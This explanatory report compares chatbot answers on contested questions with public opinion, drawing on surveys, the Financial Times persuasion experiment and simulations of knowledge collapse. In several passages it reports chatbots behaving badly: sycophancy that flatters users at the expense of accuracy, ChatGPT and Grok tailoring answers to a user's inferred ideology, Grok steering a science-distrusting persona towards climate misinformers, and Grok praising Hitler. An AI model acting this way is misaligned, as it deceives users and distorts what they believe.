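# Language model answers compared with public opinion on contested questions

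## What is being compared, and what "better" can mean

A large language model is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer people. ChatGPT and Gemini are the most widely used chatbots built on such models in the United States. People use them to write letters and computer code, and also ask them about contested questions, such as whether crime is rising, who will win an election, or whether the state should pay for childcare. Whether the chatbots' answers are better or worse than what the public believes and says depends on what they are compared with and by what standard. Researchers have used several comparisons and standards, and some of their apparent disagreements result from these different choices.

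### How many people ask

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users above 1 billion. Outside work, the largest category of use is "asking", meaning requests for information or clarification. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults said in February 2026 that they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. About 42% of all US adults use them to search for information.

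Getting news is a less common use of chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), a Pew report, found that 15% of US adults were getting news from chatbots at least sometimes by August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% never did, and 1% named chatbots as their preferred news source. Of those who ever get news this way, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

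The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose worldwide from 7% to 10% in a year. Press Gazette, a journalism trade publication, noted that the institute's data showed no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Pew did record a rise in the United States, but it asked about getting news from chatbots "at least sometimes" rather than weekly, so both may be right. People who use chatbots for news are not representative of the public. The Reuters Institute found weekly use at 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable.

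Even fewer people use chatbots for election information, which is the measured use closest to contested questions. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of adults were using them for information about the US midterms in October 2026, weeks before the vote. But people also encounter model answers in search engines, which now show a model's summary above their links. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and that the share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. According to *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026), seven in ten adults get news through search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true. So many people probably read a model's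 account of a disputed matter without ever opening a chatbot.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Training starts with prediction. Developers cut a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model until it gives a high probability to whichever token comes next. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

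A base model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying together the chance of each token given everything before it. It uses these chances to continue text. If the text so far is an angry blog post, a good continuation is more of the same angry post. Truth matters at this stage only to the extent that true sentences are more likely.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the usual steps. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with example answers. In preference training, they use people's choices between several answers. One method uses those choices to build a second model that scores answers, then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a scoring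 model, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In both methods, raters compare answers, but nobody asks them what share of the population agrees with each one.

When a user types a question, the finished model still produces probabilities for the possible replies, and the software uses them to draw one. The user sees that reply but not the probabilities. Suppose a model must reply "agree" or "disagree" to some policy and gives "agree" a probability of 0.7. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the software draws "agree" about 70 times in 100. At T = 0.5, it draws "agree" about 84 times in 100, since 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) is roughly 0.84. As T approaches zero, the probability of "agree" approaches 1.

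This is why careful studies ask each question many times. A single reply can't show whether a model's position is steady or random. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties, in seven European countries. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions, 30 times per version, for 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers on each policy issue into a stance between −1 and 1, where a value near zero means that the model's answers don't consistently favor either side.

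### Why the answer is not a vote

A language model trained on a large amount of human writing can still misrepresent public opinion, because the people who write about an issue may hold different views from those who don't. Suppose that 600 of a town's 1,000 adults favour a new bypass, and that 50 people write to the local paper about it, 40 of them against. A model trained only on those letters would predict opposition four times in five, although most residents are in favour. If the archive kept only the letters that an editor thought well written, the proportion would shift again, for reasons unrelated to the bypass.

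Some people publish daily and most publish little, and developers then filter and weight the text they collect for training. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, an essay on AI as a centralising technology, names Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and a family of scientific journals among the largest sources in one widely used dataset. It concludes that newspapers and academic publishers count for far more in training than their share of the internet would suggest.

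Ceron and colleagues measured the political leaning of the training data for three openly documented model families. Most documents had no political leaning, but among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. The post-training data held less political material than the pre-training data, about 2.5% of documents against 5.4%, but was more lopsided. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the documents and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. That is a strong association, though eight issues are few, and the researchers say they have not shown that changing the text would change the answers. The ratios also count documents rather than people, so they cannot by themselves measure the distance between a model and any electorate.

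Post-training then changes the result in ways that differ between developers. In the one model family for which Ceron and colleagues had the data from every stage, the base model already leaned in the same direction as its successors. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and finished versions of several models on conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference. After post-training, Llama gave more weight to the preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral followed the norm more closely. There would be no reason for this split if the answers were simply the sum of what people have written.

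Models may still have information about what people think. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), researchers asked models to estimate how a population's answers divide. In most conditions, the finished models' estimates were closer to the real survey results than an even split across the options. But a model's default answer, the one it gives when asked directly and not told to play a particular person, need not reflect such an estimate. Post-training also tends to narrow the variety of default answers.

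### Four things to compare it with

Public opinion is the distribution of views in a whole population, and pollsters usually estimate it by questioning a representative sample. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the term covers both the beliefs people hold and the responses researchers elicit from them with imperfect instruments. The two can differ, because someone who has never thought about an issue may still tick a box when asked about it.

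Public debate is what people say in public, and it over-represents those who choose to speak. It is also what most people encounter. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that social media and video networks have become the most widely used route to news. A model's training text comes largely from what people chose to publish, so it probably resembles public debate more than public opinion.

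A poll measures what people believe, while pooling a crowd's judgements uses their answers to estimate the truth. Pooling combines many separate estimates, by an average or a majority vote, into one answer that may be more accurate than most of the individual estimates because their errors partly cancel. If 60% of people believe something false, a poll that reports this figure is accurate, but a majority vote based on the same replies gives the wrong answer.

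Model answers can also be compared with expert opinion, the views of people with training and a record in the subject. The Argument claims that developers use post-training to steer models towards mainstream expert consensus. The essay does not measure this, but if it is right, a gap between models and the public is partly the existing gap between experts and the public.

It matters what the model is compared with. A model could easily be more accurate than the typical social media post but less accurate than a good panel of forecasters, and a writer could report either result as a finding about "models and people".

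### Fact, forecast and value

A contested question is one on which a population is substantially divided. Some contested questions are factual, such as whether violent crime rose last year. Evidence exists on these, even if it is incomplete, and some people's answers are wrong. Others are forecasts, such as whether unemployment will be higher in a year. Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, but people can agree in advance on how to score them.

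People can agree on the facts and still disagree on a question of value. One of the statements that Ceron and colleagues used concerns free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. Two people could accept all the relevant facts, including the cost and the effect on parents' employment, and differ over the policy because they disagree about what the state owes to families.

Most live disputes mix the three, and a model can err by presenting a value judgement as though evidence had settled it, or by treating a settled fact as one view among several. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists a general inability to separate belief from fact among the main weaknesses of these systems in elections.

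### Four standards, and one answer scored on each

Accuracy is the share of an answer's claims that are true, or, for a forecast, how close the stated probability came to the outcome. Representativeness is how closely a set of answers matches the distribution of views in a population. Range of views is how many of the serious positions a reader sees, and whether each is described in a way its holders would accept.

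Checkability is whether a reader can trace a claim to something outside the model, such as a document or a count. Readers may not check a claim even when they can. Across 27 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% of people always or often click through to the original source, which suggests that fewer than half of those who use chatbots for news regularly click through.

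Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. If a model attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 claims and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration matters alongside checkability because it helps readers judge how much to rely on claims they have not checked. Readers can be badly calibrated too. CSIS describes a study in which people used a model that supplied incorrect information. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 40% to 76%.

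An invented example shows how much the standards can differ. A country's official count of violent crimes fell last year, and the count is sound. A poll finds that 60% of adults believe violent crime rose and 40% believe it fell. Researchers ask four models the same question, 100 times each. They score each model's representativeness as half the sum of the absolute differences between its shares of answers and the public's, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

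| What the model answers | Correct answers | Distance from public opinion | Views a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It fell", every time | 100 of 100 | 0.6 | One |
| "It rose", every time | 0 of 100 | 0.4 | One |
| "It rose" 60 times, "it fell" 40 times | 40 of 100 | 0 | One per reply, both across replies |
| "Some think it rose, others that it fell", every time | None, since it never commits | No score, for the same reason | Both |

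Among the models with a score, the truthful one is the least representative. The model that repeats the majority view is wrong every time, and it does not represent the public very well because it leaves out the 40% who were right. Only the third model matches public opinion exactly, but it misleads six users in ten. The fourth model says nothing false and shows the full range of opinion, but a user who wanted to know about crime learns nothing about it.

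A fifth model could reply that the count fell, link to the count, and add that most people believe the opposite. That reply is accurate and checkable, and it shows both views. Its verdict is still 0.6 away from public opinion, but few people would object to that on a question of fact. If the question were about free childcare instead of crime, with the same 60–40 split, the column of correct answers would be blank. The fifth model would have no count to link to, and its distance from the public would be much harder to justify.

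## The case that language models improve on public debate

People who expect language models to improve public discussion usually compare them with social media rather than with polls. They ask whether a chatbot's answers are more accurate and less extreme than the posts someone would otherwise read, and they don't much mind if those answers differ from majority opinion. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made this case for scientific questions in Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* (2025), and the journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar case for news and politics in *Pro-social media* (2026). The Ukrainian site Hvylya reports that the philosopher Dan Williams built on Matthews's argument in the essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026).

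### The comparison with social media

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, gathers much of the evidence against social media in a 2026 essay that Asia Times republished. An audit of Twitter found that its ranking algorithm showed users more emotionally charged and hostile political posts than a chronological feed would. Another study found that social media users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative news articles. Casual users are leaving the platforms, while the most partisan users stay and post the most. If these findings are right, the posts people see are an unreliable source on what the population thinks and even less reliable on the facts.

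Williams puts less of the blame on algorithms. In an earlier essay, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, he argues that critics overstate how easily viral content manipulates people and remember older media too fondly. He calls social media a democratising technology because, in his view, it shifted influence from editors and experts to ordinary people, many of whom already held views that the editors had kept out. He expects language models to return some of that influence to experts, and he openly defends them as a less democratic but more reliable source of information.

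The possible gain depends on how much harm social media did. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that polarisation between Democrats and Republicans began to rise in the 1970s. A chatbot that undid all the effects of social media would leave whatever caused that earlier rise in place. The gain also depends on what chatbots replace. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that any judgement about their effects should start with the question "Compared to what?" Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines instead of scrolling through angry posts will probably learn more, but the benefit is less obvious if the chatbot replaces a doctor or a good newspaper.

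### Converging and diverging media

Matthews divides communication technologies into diverging ones, which move people's beliefs apart by giving them more varied accounts of events, and converging ones, which bring beliefs closer together by giving people similar accounts.

Matthews's classic example of divergence is the printing press. Drawing on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, he explains that hand copying could barely preserve the texts Europe already had. Printing let scholars compare many texts and see where they contradicted one another, and it let Lutherans spread their ideas in a way that earlier heretics could not. Matthews also considers social media divergent because its algorithms choose different material for each user.

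His main example of convergence is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts, and 75% still were a decade later. A broadcaster gains few viewers by being different when there are three channels rather than dozens, so the networks made similar programmes and relied on the same official sources.

Matthews thinks language models are closer to television than to social media. In January 2026, an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and people on X argued over whether she had been trying to run him over. Some asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answered that she had not, and that lethal force was unjustified, although many conservatives in the discussion wanted the opposite answer. Matthews reports that the Claude, GPT and Gemini models of the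 time gave similar replies. The example shows what he means by convergence, though it is a single case and the question about lethal force was partly legal and moral.

Radio and printing do not fit neatly into the two categories. John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, groups radio with television as a medium for elites and experts. A commenter on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) objected that American radio served minority and niche interests better than television did, partly because programmes cost less to make. Noah Smith cites Charles Coughlin, who used radio in the 1930s to call for an end to democracy. Printing divided people, but according to The Argument, it also spread a common form of English based on London's and gave the authorities tighter control over what people wrote.

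How many organisations control a medium, and what each can gain by being different, may therefore matter more than the technology. Smith himself attributes the staid American media of the mid-20th century to local newspaper monopolies and a shortage of broadcast spectrum. By the same reasoning, models should keep giving similar answers only while a few companies make them and compete for the same broad public. The Argument expects this to last because only the largest companies and states can afford to train a leading model, even though a single workstation can now run an older one.

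### Why models might favour the evidence

Language models could all give similar answers and still be wrong, so people who argue that they improve on public debate also give reasons to expect the shared answer to be a good one.

Their explanation starts with the training text, which draws heavily on newspapers and academic publishers. Hausfather argues that prediction favours the claims most common in that text, and that post-training pushes replies further towards the mainstream. Many chatbots also search for current documents before answering, which moves the reply towards whatever those documents support. The Argument adds that the leading companies hire from the same few thousand researchers, who take their training practices with them when they change jobs. Hausfather acknowledges the drawback that new claims start with a low probability because few people have written about them. A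 model that doesn't search may therefore repeat a consensus that experts have recently abandoned.

Commercial interest is supposed to push in the same direction. Social media companies earn money from attention, and outrage attracts attention. Williams, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), argues that AI companies are instead trying to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone, and that partisan or false answers make the product worse. Such answers also expose the companies to lawsuits and bad publicity. In 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to reverse many of the changes. Hausfather doubts that many large companies would want their brands associated with such output.

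But companies also want customers to come back. From Arse to Elbow argues that people won't use a product that keeps telling them they are wrong, which gives developers a reason to make chatbots agreeable. The incentive to be accurate is probably strongest where customers soon discover mistakes, as they do with computer code. It may be much weaker on political questions, where a user can believe a false answer for years without being harmed by it.

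Williams also thinks chatbots are better than human experts at explaining themselves. Someone who worries that vaccines cause autism can describe a particular doubt, get an answer to it, and keep asking follow-up questions without exhausting anyone's patience. The replies are usually polite. He says experts can come across as condescending when they try to educate the public, and people resist being talked down to. Some experimental evidence supports this. Smith cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

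The last part of the explanation is that language models give everyone much the same answer. Hausfather contrasts a chatbot's single reply with a search engine's list of results, which a person who distrusts vaccines can go down until a page confirms the suspicion. Search engines are changing in this respect too. The Argument cites a study from early 2026 in which the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72% when an AI summary appeared.

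This step is the least secure, because Matthews says only that models behave basically the same way for everyone until users give them context, and most long conversations contain plenty of it. His biggest reservation is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. He suspects it leads to serious delusions only in a minority of users, after very long exchanges, but admits he doesn't know. Milder adjustment seems more common. *AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok adapted their answers to the ideology they could infer from a conversation.

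### Grok as a test case

Grok is a useful test of the argument because its owner has openly tried to change its politics. If even Grok gives the same answers as its competitors, the training text must have a strong influence. Hausfather, who often argues with climate sceptics on X, finds Grok "surprisingly consistent" in giving scientifically accurate answers on climate change, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified crops. He bases this on his own experience of these exchanges, not on a systematic sample.

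Others have had different results on climate. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes Grok answers that included criticism of "extreme rhetoric on both sides" and the claim that the urgency of the problem depended on one's perspective. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who has tested models for years, told the magazine that answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini match the scientific consensus.

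The campaign group Global Witness ran a more direct test during the COP30 climate conference in November 2025. For *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), researchers introduced themselves to Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI either as someone who liked scientists and trusted mainstream media, or as someone who disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 was not real and preferred online influencers. Neither introduction mentioned climate. The researchers then asked the same seven questions in the same order, including whom they could trust to tell them the truth about climate.

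Grok recommended climate scientists and journalists to the first persona and a list of "climate truth-tellers", including known climate misinformers, to the second. It also questioned whether someone was manipulating climate data. ChatGPT named some of the same kind of people to the second persona but warned that scientists dispute many of their claims. Meta AI gave both personas nearly the same information. Seven questions are too few to rank the three companies, but the results show that a chatbot can answer a plain question well and give much worse answers to a user who says they distrust science. Hausfather's observation and the Global Witness result could both be correct, because most people who tag Grok on X don't introduce themselves that way.

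Chatbots also disagree with each other more often than the Minneapolis example suggests. Smith cites work by Renault and colleagues on almost 1.7 million requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot, to check posts. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time in a sample of 100 posts. People probably ask for checks on posts that are unusually hard to judge, so agreement on everyday factual questions may be higher.

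Hausfather thinks models could split along political lines, with people choosing the one that shares their views. He expects the largest companies' models to stay close to the mainstream while some smaller ones become more ideological. He says Grokipedia, an alternative to Wikipedia, is meant to replace it in the training of some future models. That would weaken the first step of the argument, because the models would no longer be trained on the same text.

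### The *Financial Times* experiment

On 28 March 2026, Burn-Murdoch published an attempt to measure which way chatbots push their users. According to Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, which gave him tens of thousands of real responses on policy and social beliefs. He tested Grok, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Each chatbot discussed every topic several times with users simulated by language models. Half of these users gave no information about their politics, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch matched users to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots partisans prefer.

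GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved users towards the centre-left by similar amounts. This was a small step to the left for most users, but a step towards the centre for those on the far left. Grok moved most users to the right and conservative hardliners towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch also found that people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged elections, and that chatbots almost never endorsed these theories.

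A week later, James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, attacked the method in UnHerd (2026). His first objection is that no human being changed their mind in the experiment. Models tend to be agreeable, and nobody has shown that a model playing a voter responds to an argument as a voter would. His second objection concerns the calculation. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch took the simulated user's starting position and the chatbot's response and averaged them, with a weight of 80% on the user and 20% on the chatbot. If u is the user's position and c is the chatbot's, then:

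new position = 0.8u + 0.2c

The amount of movement in this formula comes from the weight chosen for the chatbot and is not a finding about people. Suppose that positions run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, and that a chatbot answers −1 to everyone. With a weight of 20% on the chatbot, a user who starts at 9 finishes at 7, and a user who starts at −9 finishes at −7.4. The gap between them falls by one fifth, from 18 to 14.4. It would fall by one fifth whatever the chatbot answered, as long as both users got the same answer. With a weight of 5% it would fall by one twentieth, and with a weight of zero it would not fall at all.

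Burn-Murdoch justified the weight by citing a study of persuasion published in *Science*. According to LSE's summary, almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed more than 700 political issues with 19 models, and the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. Rosen-Birch points out that the study tested models whose task was to persuade. It can't show that an ordinary conversation moves everyone a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's own position.

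His third objection, that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, seems to be mistaken. Hvylya quotes Burn-Murdoch as writing that hardliners on both sides still moved away from extreme beliefs, on average, when the chatbots knew their politics. The formula does not guarantee this result. If a chatbot simply repeated each user's opinion, c would equal u and nobody would move. If it compromised, answering 3.5 to the user at 9 and −5.5 to the user at −9, the gap would shrink only to 16.2. Since the simulated hardliners moved inwards, the chatbots' answers to them must have been less extreme on average than the hardliners' starting opinions. A chatbot might still defer more to a real person in a long conversation than these chatbots did to simulated users.

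The survey scale raises a separate problem. From Arse to Elbow notes that Burn-Murdoch's charts put most Americans left of centre, with many at the left extreme. After an exchange with him on Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the questions exaggerated the differences between the parties, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If that is right, some of the movement away from the extreme was away from the views of a president who won two elections. The blogger also asks why users' opinions still looked polarised afterwards instead of gathering in the middle. The formula largely explains this, because moving everyone a fifth of the way towards the same point brings two peaks of opinion closer together without merging them.

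The experiment is better evidence of where the chatbots' answers lie. On this scale, all four gave answers less extreme than the hardliners' views. Three were to the left of most users, and Grok was to the right. An average near the centre can still hide strong positions on particular topics that cancel out. The leftward lean of most models agrees with other work, including the earlier academic studies mentioned in Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* test. But Brookings, a Washington think tank, ran its own tests and warns that political questionnaires oversimplify people's beliefs and can't fully capture how chatbots behave in long conversations.

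*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomised trials with representative American samples in which chatbots reduced polarisation. This makes Burn-Murdoch's conclusion more plausible, although a chatbot used deliberately to reduce polarisation may affect people differently from one they consult about the news.

### Expert opinion, moderate opinion and dissent

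Burn-Murdoch describes the chatbots' positions as both moderate and aligned with experts, but a moderate position can differ from the expert one. On climate change, for example, a position halfway between the scientists and the sceptics would have been moderate but wrong. From Arse to Elbow describes how news organisations undermined the expert consensus on climate change by giving airtime to lobbyists and sceptics for the sake of balance.

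Williams expects language models to spread expert opinion. Smith argues that because their training text comes from both Democrats and Republicans, users get something close to the country's average view, including that of the quiet majority who rarely post. A model can't do both when experts and the public disagree. The weight of newspapers and academic publishers in the training text supports Williams's view. Smith concedes in a note that getting everyone to agree is a different task from getting them to believe the right thing.

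Williams accepts that experts are often biased and partisan, and that sycophancy and personalisation introduce "genuine biases" into models' answers. He claims that models will still be much more reliable than most of the sources people use. From Arse to Elbow replies that models will be wrong wherever expert opinion is currently wrong, and that some fringe opinions may turn out to be right. Both points can be true. A person who followed expert opinion on every factual question would probably be right more often than one who followed social media, but would also share every mistake the experts made.

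Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed to gather facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and officials. Hvylya notes that, unlike in Lippmann's proposal, commercial companies are now doing this work. Roper finds Williams's argument attractive but doubts that these companies care about holding the powerful to account, and thinks the public may just have exchanged one set of media owners for another. He mentions reports that Google has tested rewriting publishers' headlines without their permission, which would give the company control over some of the evidence as well as the summary.

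Matthews, who subtitled his essay "one cheer for LLMs", acknowledges that his favourite comparison, the three networks, has an unattractive side. The networks gave Americans a shared picture of events, but it was limited, slanted and hard to challenge. In 1961, the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were riding buses through the South to oppose segregation. Within a few years, broadcasters could say the same things about civil disobedience without getting into trouble, because opinion in the country and in the newsrooms had changed.

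## The case that language models impoverish public debate

Critics fear that language models will limit public debate much as the network newscasts did. They make two arguments, which require different evidence. The narrowing argument is that people who take their answers from a few similar systems will encounter fewer ideas that are local, held by a minority or not yet accepted, and that the loss will grow as later models are trained on the narrower text that results. The substitution argument is that even a model that described every view accurately could weaken democracy if people consulted it instead of working out their opinions with others and holding someone responsible for the result.

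### How answers could narrow

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace the problem to how developers train models. Training for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations to get better performance in common ones. Members of small groups and people who appear little in the training text are most likely to get poor answers. Models also do badly with anything new, and may give no sign that a question is unfamiliar.

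If a hundred people consult different books and one book is wrong, somebody will probably notice the contradiction, but if they all ask the same model, nobody has a conflicting source. A model could also change a debate by omitting things, even if everything it says is true. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that the knowledge people can easily reach affects which issues they consider important, and so what politicians work on.

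Later language models may learn from text that earlier ones wrote. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues named the resulting deterioration "model collapse". *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reproduces one of their examples, in which each generation of a small model learned from the previous one's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with muddled remarks about architecture, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Rare material disappears first, because a finite sample of text may contain none of it.

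A hypothetical example shows why new human writing matters in training. Suppose that 10% of what people write on an issue expresses a minority view, and that every model expresses the view half as often as it appears in the training text. If each new model learned only from the previous model's output, the view's share of answers would fall from 5% in the first model to 2.5% in the second and 1.25% in the third. If half the training text instead came from people who still expressed the view 10% of the time, and half from the previous model, the share would settle at about 3.3%, a third of the view's frequency in human writing.

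This protection works only while human writing stays independent of the models. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of models that retrieve documents before answering, found that their answers narrow when the retrieved documents are their own earlier output. The study adds that human authors could have the same effect. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made, then write an article from its list without further help from AI. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, although its substance came from the model. Writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

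### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Unlike language models, people can choose what they learn from. Peterson asks whether they would seek out the missing material, and when they would not. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of the information they believe is available and useful. These beliefs matter because information that nobody thinks is worth looking for is effectively lost, even if it is still available.

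His simulation represents all the knowledge on a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The curve is a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails than a normal curve. Peterson calls this a metaphor and does not claim that truth really has this shape. The simulation runs for 100 rounds and works as follows:

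1. Each of 25 people can draw a sample from the whole curve at full price, draw one from an AI source at a discount, or do nothing. The AI source covers only the middle of the curve, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
2. The program fits a smooth curve to the 100 most recent samples, whichever source they came from. This curve stands for public knowledge.
3. People earn a reward if their sample brings the public curve closer to the true one. A sample that cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 earns 0.1, multiplied by a personal factor that makes discoveries worth more to some people than to others.
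4. Nobody knows in advance what a sample will be worth, so people estimate its value from earlier rounds. A learning rate sets how quickly they revise these estimates.
5. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that the current public curve shows the full breadth of knowledge, and draws its samples from a curve of that width.

Peterson measures the distance between the true curve, p, and the public curve, q, with a standard formula called the Hellinger distance. It is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap:

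H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

People choose the AI source over the full one when the saving is worth more to them than the knowledge they expect to give up. If a full sample costs c, an AI sample costs δc and a person's factor is θ, the condition is:

(1 − δ)c > θ(v_full − v_AI)

Here v_full and v_AI are the person's current estimates of what each kind of sample contributes. Every AI sample adds weight to the middle of the public curve and makes rare ideas look rarer than they are. This harm is spread across the whole community, so the buyer has little reason to consider it. But as the tails thin, a rare sample does more to correct the public curve and earns a larger reward. Knowledge collapses when people are too slow to notice this reward, or when the discount is large enough to outweigh it.

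With Peterson's default settings and no discount, the distance from the truth after nine generations was 0.09. A 20% discount raised it to 0.22, and a 50% discount raised it to 0.40. Peterson describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

The simulation also shows several ways to avoid collapse. With no discount, public knowledge converges on the truth. If people revise their estimates quickly, they go back to the full source even when it costs considerably more. Widening the AI source to two standard deviations on each side makes its effect minimal. Without new generations, the tails still thin out, but the loss does not keep growing. With them, it makes little difference whether generations change every 3 rounds or every 20. Peterson suggests that a generation could also be one step in a chain of AI systems, such as a model summarising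 an article that another model wrote, and that the process could then be fast.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how narrow the AI source is. A source that stops at 0.75 standard deviations leaves out more than 40% of the true curve, while one that stops at two leaves out only about 5%. Nothing in the simulation shows which is closer to a real chatbot. The true curve also contains only genuine knowledge, so the simulation measures the harm of losing neglected truths but not the benefit of losing falsehoods.

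### When people stop learning

Knowledge could also collapse because AI advice is too good. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who study a subject acquire both, and some of the general knowledge they gain becomes available to everyone else. A summary from MIT's Stone Center, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), gives the example of a software engineer who solves a rare bug and posts the solution on the forum Stack Overflow. If an AI system solves the bug, the engineer has less reason to learn and may post nothing.

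General knowledge goes out of date, so a community has to keep learning to maintain it. If this shared knowledge falls below a critical level, individual learning is no longer worth the effort, and the knowledge shrinks further. In the researchers' model, this happens only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people respond by putting much less effort into learning. Better ways of pooling what people know, such as public forums and open repositories, make this decline less likely.

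This model leads to almost the opposite remedy from Peterson's. In his simulation, an AI source that covered more of the truth would do less harm. Acemoglu and colleagues find that greater accuracy can do more harm. The Stone Center describes a policy of temporarily halting agentic AI, which gives people advice tailored to their situation, and then permanently capping its accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that deliberately imprecise AI is politically and competitively infeasible in most cases. It adds that the model's main result depends on how far people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure, and on an increasingly doubtful assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. The Stone Center cites falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as suggestive evidence, but people might just be getting the same knowledge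 elsewhere.

People may be able to protect themselves if they can tell when an answer has failed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn for themselves, copy one another, or learn from an AI system that tracked the population's average. The simulation reproduced Rogers' paradox, the finding from the study of cultural evolution that easy copying need not leave a population better off, because copiers contribute no new information. The paradox disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. A gardener whose tomatoes die will probably look for better advice, but someone who copied an opinion about free childcare gets no such sign that it failed. This protection is therefore probably weakest on the questions that divide people most.

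### A few companies and what everyone hears

The narrowing has so far been unintentional. But if a few models supply much of what people learn, their owners could also narrow it on purpose. *Narrowing the Horizon* warns that a few dominant institutions, many of them private, would then have the authority to decide which knowledge gets passed on. Governments could also pressure these companies. Farrell, in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, cites the Trump administration's "anti woke AI" executive order as an example of efforts to turn models into "political-cultural chokepoints".

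One reply is that owners can't easily control a model's politics. From Arse to Elbow quotes Noah Smith as saying that developers struggle to pass on their own bias, but objects that the chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's experiment leaned the way their owners would probably like. The MechaHitler episode suggests that owners can shift a model's politics but may not be able to control the result.

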